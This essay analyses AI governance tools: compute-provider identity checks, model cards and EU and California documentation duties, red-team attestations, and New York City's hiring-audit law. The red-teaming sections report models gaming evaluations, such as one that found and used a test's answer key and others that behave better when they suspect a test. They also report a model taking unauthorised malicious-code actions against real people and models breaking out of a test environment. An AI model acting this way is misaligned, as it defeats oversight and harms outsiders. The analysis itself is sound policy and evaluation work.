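Suppose a provider has one million customers, and 100 of them are malicious. Its check catches 80% of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The provider therefore flags 80 malicious customers and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 0.8% of the flagged customers are malicious.

The check in this example is quite accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because honest customers outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. Even a small error rate among honest customers produces far more flags than there are malicious customers. Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely help, since the share of correct flags would still be only 1%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 7%.

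The check can still be useful even though few of its flags are correct. If staff spent an hour on each flag, the provider would need about six full-time employees, which a large company can afford. But refusing every flagged customer would be a mistake, because the provider would turn away about 125 honest customers for each malicious one.

The result changes if the provider checks only a small group that contains many of the malicious customers, such as customers who want enough chips to train a very large model. The check is equally accurate in each row below.

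| Customers checked | Malicious customers among them | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | About 10 | 81% |

The improvement comes entirely from choosing a group in which malicious customers are more common. If they were no more common among the 1,000 than among other customers, the group would probably contain none, and checking it would serve no purpose.

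However, checking only the smaller group means the provider catches 40 malicious customers instead of 80, because it never examines the 50 outside the group. That is worth accepting if those 50 can do little harm with the computing they rent. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, because training an advanced model takes so much computing. But they concede that some specialised models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing much computing, and their scheme would miss the people who train them.

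These numbers also depend on the provider being able to identify the high-risk group. A computing threshold does this automatically, but staff have to use their judgement to apply a category such as "suspicious purpose". In the shell-company and bank experiments, many firms treated obviously risky customers much like safe ones, so a computing threshold may work better even though it captures less of what makes a customer dangerous.

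### When a refused customer tries somewhere else

A customer refused by one provider can go to another, so catching 80% of malicious customers at one provider doesn't prevent 80% of the harm. If a malicious customer tries five providers, and each independently has an 80% chance of catching them, the chance that at least one lets them in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With two providers it is 36%, and with 20 it is 99%.

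The 67% figure assumes that the five providers' checks are independent. If all five use the same software, a forged document will pass either every check or none, and the customer's chance of getting in would stay at 20% however many providers there were. The real figure probably lies between 20% and 67%.

Identity checks are easier to enforce in advanced computing than in the market for shell companies because there are far fewer sellers. In the first experiment, 8.4% of approaches in the international sample produced an offer without identification. At that rate, a criminal who emailed 12 firms would have about a 65% chance of at least one such offer, and there were thousands of firms to try. Only a few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. A regulator can inspect five companies thoroughly, and they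 can warn each other about a customer more easily than thousands could. The warnings may need legal protection, since American competition law can restrict what rivals tell each other.

Intermediaries weaken this advantage. A reseller may rent chips in bulk and rent them out to its own clients, so the cloud provider checks the reseller but not the people who use the chips. AI developers have the same problem when another company builds an app on their model and serves thousands of users through one account. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate resellers' clients where relevant. That helps only if the reseller gives accurate answers, and the check can fail at each additional intermediary.

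Freely available models limit how much developers' identity checks can achieve. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer, without an account that the developer could check or close. An identity check on a better model therefore protects people only while the free models lack its dangerous abilities. If a free model catches up after nine months, the check has protected people for at most nine months, and a law that still requires it after that preserves a control with little remaining benefit. The check may still help with abilities that free models have not reached.

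Checks on computing power should stay effective somewhat longer than checks on AI models, because a person who downloads a free model still needs many chips to train a much stronger one. Cloud providers can also correct a mistake by ending a customer's access as soon as they discover a false identity, whereas a government can't recall a chip that has gone abroad.

Records from identity checks are useful even if the provider turns nobody away. If investigators find a dangerous model, the provider's files may show who rented the chips, when, and who paid. A false name makes the files less useful, but the payment or the dates may still provide a lead. Investigators use bank reports in much the same way, consulting them in cases that usually start from other sources.

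Some malicious customers may never apply because they know about the check, though others may try to evade it. Bank history offers only a hint of the deterrent effect. According to Egan and Heim, banks filed many more cash transaction reports after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and customers became more evasive.

A customer could split a computing project between providers or accounts, much as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 rule. Two deposits of $5,500 are worth as much as one of $11,000, but the training of a large model is harder to split because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one closely connected cluster. The check is therefore likely to deter more people than the cash rule did, unless developers find ways to train large models efficiently across distant data centres.

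## Model cards and other required documentation

Unlike an identity check, a model card can't turn anybody away, so any benefit has to come from what its writers and readers do.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when Mitchell worked at Google. Their template covers a model's basic details, intended uses, training data, test data, test results, ethical concerns and caveats. They asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. They wrote example cards for a smile detector and a model that scored online comments for toxicity, but they did not test whether cards reduced harm.

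### How a card could prevent harm

Suppose a model that transcribes emergency calls gets 4% of words wrong on average, but 15% when the caller has a strong regional accent. A model card can protect those callers only if the developer measures errors by accent and publishes the 15% figure. The person choosing software for a call centre then has to read the figure, understand it and act on it, for example by buying another model or having staff check the transcripts.

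A model card leads to action on a fault only if the developer measures and discloses the fault and a buyer notices the disclosure and acts on it. If developers measure 80% of faults and disclose half of those, and buyers notice 20% of the disclosures and act on half of those, then buyers act on 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4%, of faults. A law that guaranteed disclosure of measured faults would raise this to 8%. Getting buyers to notice every disclosure, without such a law, would raise it to 20%.

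A model card can also be useful even if nobody reads it, because a developer who measures the errors may fix them before release. Requiring publication could encourage such fixes, since companies dislike publishing bad results, but it could also make companies less willing to look for faults they would have to disclose.

### From a voluntary template to a legal duty

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the site built model cards into its pages. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sections on bias, risks and limitations remained optional. The largest AI companies now publish longer documents that they often call system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that, strictly speaking, a system card covers a whole product and a model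 card covers only the model, but that the two overlap in practice.

The EU AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document them. A provider can follow a Code of Practice, whose documentation rules appear in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code must record a set list of facts about each model, update the record when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The updating rule should help with models that developers retrain under the same name.

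The Code's documentation form, which IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* reproduces, specifies who receives each item. Companies that build products on the model receive the items meant for them without asking, while the authorities must request theirs. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

The form has a field for the energy used in training, to two significant figures, but none for safety test results or known faults. Companies that build on a model can request more information about its limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. A company building call-centre software would therefore have to know to ask about accents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories with the most capable models must also send the EU's AI Office a separate Safety and Security Model Report. The office therefore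 receives safety information that the form leaves out.

California relies more on publication. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law, so companies that already published thorough cards had little to change. A California State Assembly analysis calls the law "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety.

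Both sets of duties apply in December 2026. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

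A document published at release comes too late to help prevent harm that a model causes inside the company before then. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers increasingly use very capable models internally to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. They suggest what developers should disclose about this use in public system cards and in the private periodic reports that the newer rules require.

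### What developers write down

Researchers have studied disclosure more than any other step because they can collect thousands of public cards and check their contents. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to identify which sections developers had filled in.

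| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had built a model, but most said nothing about its limitations, even for the 100 most downloaded models. Of the limitations sections that did appear in those 100 models' cards, 89% contained a disclaimer, such as that the model was "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer from blame, but it doesn't help a buyer predict which callers the software will misunderstand.

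By January 2026, 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, according to Chae and colleagues. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures that developers had seen. If a law had required only a card, almost all of these models would already have complied.

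Cards from the leading companies contain much more, but they are hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations of five recent cards, including red-teaming by several outside organisations, while Meta's card for Llama 4 emphasised topics such as environmental footprint and fine-tuning. Across a wider set of 100 cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. If a card doesn't mention a risk, a reader can't tell whether the developer found nothing, didn't look, or chose not to say.

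The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the data and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest scores.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | How researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
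| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the rest |

The fall in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became much more secretive, because the researchers also changed many of the indicators and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

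Most companies disclosed evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions before can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

The 2025 index appeared before SB 53 took effect and European enforcement began, so it can serve as a baseline. If the next edition keeps the same indicators, it could help show whether the new laws increase disclosure, though it won't measure changes in harm.

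### Whether readers act on a card

The most direct experiment on the effect of model cards measured downloads. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes per model. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards did not change.

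Among the 16 models in the later batch, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the earlier batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group. Chance explains this difference at least as well as the researchers' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. They tested few models, and the batches were only a week apart, in mid-November 2022, so the three weeks after each one included the holiday.

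Even a reliable rise in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. A card that warned people away from an unsuitable model would reduce its downloads, so an effective warning would look like a failure in this experiment.

Later studies found little evidence that users choose models for their safety documentation. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much governance and safety information its card contained. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 Hugging Face models, found small associations between popularity and several features of documentation. The 18 popular cards examined more closely usually contained example code and links to research papers or code. Users may value a card mainly as an instruction manual, though popular models also tend to come from teams that have more resources to write good documentation.

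*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes a study in which analysts thought aloud while exploring a standard model card and an interactive version. The study could show what confuses readers, but because the researchers paid each participant $125, it couldn't show how many people would open a card unprompted.

Experiments inside companies are also rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work and found only two controlled experiments. Companies increasingly use documentation, guidelines and software tools, but their staff often lack the training and support to use them well. A company could therefore easily produce the required documents without changing how it builds models. Deng and colleagues want regulation to favour "substantive accountability over procedural compliance".

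### Paperwork that software produces

Software can make a document easy to produce without making anyone think about its contents. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, about 85% came from tools that build a model and fill in part of its card automatically. This automation was probably an improvement, since a program can record energy use more reliably than a busy developer. But without those tools, almost no cards would have had the section, so its presence was poor evidence that developers cared about the subject.

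Judgements are harder to automate than measurements. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) assessed 12 online tools that tell companies which parts of the Act apply to them. Most were fixed questionnaires or decision trees rather than AI systems. The researchers entered six invented cases, such as software that ranks job applicants, into eight of the tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

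The tools' reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but often failed to establish whether the user was the system's developer or its customer, although the duties depend on this. They covered risk classification more consistently than data governance or cybersecurity, and their advice often just restated the law. Tao and colleagues warn that the tools could create "a false sense of compliance". This is plausible, but they did not observe it, because they did not follow what companies did with the reports. A company that used the tools only to prepare questions for a lawyer might still benefit.

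### What disclosure duties have done elsewhere

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring companies to inform people rarely achieve their aims. Lawmakers like such laws because they seem cheap and provoke little opposition. But people face far more disclosures than they could read, and many lack the knowledge to use them. When disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to require more of it, which makes people even less likely to read it.

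Software licences are an extreme example of documents that go unread. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did spent too little time on it to read more than a small part.

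Restaurant hygiene grades seemed to show that better-designed disclosure could work. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection, which diners could read at a glance and easily act on by choosing another restaurant. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

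*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data and found that the most important of these results, the fall in illness, did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The same method found similar "effects" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, so higher grades may sometimes reflect lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens.

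Mine safety provides better evidence that disclosure can reduce harm. A 2010 American law made companies that report to the financial regulator include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners the law did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The records were already public on a government website, so the improvement must have come from including them in financial reports rather than from new information. Mines report their own injuries and might have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations, which fell by a similar amount.

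The mining result suggests that disclosure works when a company expects readers who matter to it, such as investors, to notice a bad result. It also helps that the records came from a regulator and let investors compare companies. Software licences have neither advantage, and nor do most model cards, because developers choose their own tests and write their own descriptions. Simplicity can't explain which disclosures work, since hygiene grades are much simpler than financial reports but have weaker evidence behind them.

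### Whether model cards have lost their effectiveness

Lawmakers have begun to require model cards, but the cards' effect on harm is unmeasured. The 2019 paper was a proposal, and the later experiment by Liang and colleagues measured downloads, with mixed results. Neither established that cards had reduced harm, so there is no baseline for claiming that they have become less effective.

Defenders of model cards can reply that the cards don't need ordinary readers to be useful. An auditor can compare a card with the model, a journalist can notice that a company has dropped a test it used to report, and a court can compare the card with what the company knew. If developers expect this scrutiny, they may fix faults before release, as mine owners seem to have done. In that case, a survey showing that few users open the cards would not show that the cards are ineffective.

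The transparency index gives this reply some support. When its researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Developers therefore respond to expert readers, at least by disclosing more, but the index did not measure whether they also made their models safer.

Politicians read companies' public statements too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes the reaction when OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The disclosure prompted him to press the regulator, but his complaint also suggests that the regulator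 had no better source.

Regulators need enough staff to check what they receive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, because their "trust but verify" approach depends on it. Companies that build on a model can give the AI Office some help, since they now have their own channel for complaining about poor documentation.

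How courts treat model cards could make the cards more or less useful. A developer that expects a judge to compare its card with its internal test results has a strong reason to report a known fault and perhaps to fix it. That reason disappears if judges accept the card itself as proof of care, as many did with employers' anti-discrimination policies.

The AI Office could find out whether expert readers make a difference by recording each case in which documentation led it to order a correction, or led a developer to change a model after a question. If such cases were still rare after several years, the documentation duty would be hard to defend as a safety measure without evidence that developers were fixing faults before anyone asked. Companies that build on the models might still want the documents, because they need to know which inputs a model accepts and what hardware it requires.

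## Red-team attestations and outside audits

Many model cards report that a red team attacked the model before its release. The usefulness of that statement to a reader depends on what the developer had to do before making it. A law can require that red-teaming took place, that it met a standard, or that the model passed.

Suppose two employees of a chatbot company spend an afternoon trying to misuse its new model. They succeed several times and write a page of notes, and the company releases the model the next day. If the law requires only that somebody test the model, the company has complied. A law requiring six weeks of work by outside specialists would rule out such a brief test, but the company could still comply by hiring the specialists and ignoring everything they found. To stop the release, the law would have to set a pass mark, such as a rule against releasing a model that gives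 testers usable help with a chemical weapon.

Pass marks are harder to set, though, because lawmakers have to know which test result separates a safe model from a dangerous one. A developer that needs to pass also has a reason to hire lenient testers.

### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a standard for the testing. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document what they did. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves.

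*California SB 53* (2025) does not mention red-teaming among developers' duties. A large developer chooses its own thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risks and describes them in its published framework. A developer that involved no outside evaluators could say so in its transparency report and still comply.

SB 53 lets a developer set its own pass mark, because the law requires it to follow the framework it writes. If the framework rules out releasing any model that scores above a certain level on a bioweapons test, releasing such a model breaks the law. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their commitments vague, since precise ones are easier to break.

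A red team's most alarming finding may also be exempt from California's incident reporting. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it does so during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The exception spares developers from reporting every successful test, but it also means the public learns of the finding only if the developer includes it in the summary of its assessments.

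New York's RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Law | Must testing happen? | Must it meet a standard? | Must the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, the state of the art | Only by the developer's own criteria |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks, by methods they choose | No | Only if the developer's own framework says so |

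California and New York both considered requiring outside audits and dropped the idea. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also originally required large developers to retain auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California might be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. That criticism is fair, but the audits in the California draft would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so a company could have passed by faithfully following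 a weak protocol.

The federal government briefly had its own red-teaming requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming and to require developers of the most powerful models to report their results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order mentioned red-teaming eight times. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the requirement.

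### How an accurate attestation goes stale

A developer can make a red-team result obsolete without retraining the model. Suppose testers attack a chatbot in March, when it can only write text. In June, the developer lets it read customers' email and fill in forms on websites. A hidden instruction on a web page could now make the chatbot forward a private message, a harm the March testers could not have tested for. Removing a filter that blocked certain requests would have a similar effect.

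Feffer and colleagues want a record for every red-team exercise of which version of the model the testers attacked and which safeguards were in place. Companies sometimes give expert testers a version with the safeguards removed. Those tests help show what the model can do if the safeguards fail, but the results aren't evidence that the safeguards work.

The law may also not cover the company that adds the tools. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act doesn't treat a business as a frontier developer if it only builds applications on another developer's model. If such a business connects the model to its customers' email, it owes no new transparency report, and the original developer may not know about the change.

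Red-team results can also lose value even if the product doesn't change, because attackers learn new methods. A report that testers could not make a model misbehave covers only what they tried. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks by method. In 20, people worked by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used automated searches that kept altering a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 attacked a particular part of the system. A red team that worked only by hand in 2023 might have found nothing wrong with a model that an automated search could break.

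Tests also become less useful as models improve. A developer may argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous and cite a low score on a hard test, but the test can no longer support that argument once models score well. When models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation, the test also stops showing how much more capable one model is than another.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly AI models' test scores can rise. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the model could use tools, which may account for part of the increase. The exam measures knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, but a test of dangerous knowledge could become too easy for models just as fast.

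A test can become useless for other reasons too. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software bugs. According to Epoch AI's page on it, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Researchers can switch to another benchmark within weeks. If a statute had named SWE-bench Verified, companies would have to keep running it until lawmakers amended the statute.

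### When a model recognises the test

Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites an Anthropic study that looked inside a model for signs that it recognised an evaluation, and found them in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

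Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use:

differential = rate in tests − rate in use.

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is no higher than 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% + 20%, or 25%. The model appears to be well under the 10% limit but exceeds it by 15 percentage points.

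More obvious tests would not reveal that a model behaves badly in realistic settings, and adding realistic tests helps only if the evaluator reports the two results separately. Suppose one model behaves well in every obvious test and badly in every realistic one, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half of the tests are realistic, both models average 50%.

It is less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention a test made it misbehave more in some cases. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument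 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes effects that vary in size and even direction between models. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to examine each model.

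An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how this can make an improvement impossible to interpret. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during a cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a person in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs.

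Those figures suggest that Anthropic's safety training worked, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. An attestation based on this test would have shown the same near-perfect scores whichever explanation was right.

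Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. The institute recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Such results can still exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently if it had believed real people were involved.

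Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported on simulated coding work that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. In the later investigation, the institute had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because the model recognised the simulation too often. The two projects used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that newer models get better at recognising the same test, but a model may recognise a test that its predecessor could not.

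*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A rule requiring a completed assessment by a fixed date would penalise this kind of honesty unless it allowed "we could not tell" as an answer.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

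Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming is security theatre, meaning a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They examined 104 papers and six red-teaming exercises for which they could find public accounts. The exercises covered models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2.

The exercises shared a name but differed widely. Some testers were experts who worked with a company for six or seven months before release. Others were members of the public who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to return to whatever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce. Only half of the accounts gave specific examples of what the testers had found. Companies often gave few details of their repairs, which made it hard to judge whether they had fixed the problems.

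All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the company to withhold the model. This alone isn't damning, since repairing a fault can be better than cancelling a product. But a red team that works for the developer may be reluctant to recommend cancellation, and an outside team usually can't impose it.

Feffer and colleagues also found that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They use "security theater" to criticise treating red-teaming as a solution to every risk, and they think companies may use it effectively in private. The criticism therefore applies more to a bare attestation than to the testing itself, because an outsider can't tell from the attestation whether the testing involved six months of expert work or half an hour of casual attempts. The evidence is limited to early models and to what companies chose to publish.

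Later work has not produced an agreed standard. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), in which Microsoft's testers describe their experience, accepts that it is healthy to be sceptical about how well current red-teaming works. It recommends attacking the whole product rather than only the model, which would help with the chatbot that gained access to email. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field has focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models and lost sight of red-teaming's older purpose of questioning whether a plan makes sense.

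Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE that limits what a company may conclude from a test. For example, if the evaluators saw signs that the model recognised the test, the company could report the result "under these conditions" but not use it to predict behaviour in ordinary use. They have applied TRACE only to past incidents. It would make attestations more honest, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do about a model whose ordinary behaviour nobody could establish.

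### New York City's audits of hiring software

Researchers and state auditors have examined how one AI audit requirement works in practice. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software.

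The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category by dividing its selection rate by that of the category with the highest rate. If the software recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning line, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

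The law standardises the calculation, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle whether the auditor should examine only the software or the whole hiring decision. Recruiters who ignore the software's recommendations could make hiring fairer or less fair than the audit suggests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also question which groups the audits include and how reliable the data are. They built software that automates these audits, so they know the details well but also have a product to sell.

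Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

Of the 391 employers, 18 published audits. The other 95% may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Compliance was 90% if 20 of the employers used covered software, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit could mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law never applied.

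DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by New York State's comptroller called New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. According to a statement from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, as the law requires.

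*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so the total could become large, but only if the city catches the employer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

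None of this evidence about compliance shows whether the audits make hiring fairer. If the city made every covered employer publish an audit, employers might drop biased software or vendors might fix it, but employers might also publish poor ratios and change nothing. The existing audits can't show which would happen, because nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

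Better enforcement is therefore worth trying before anyone concludes that bias audits are useless. If discrimination stayed the same after most employers had complied, the city would have grounds either to require employers to act on bad results or to repeal the audit requirement.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

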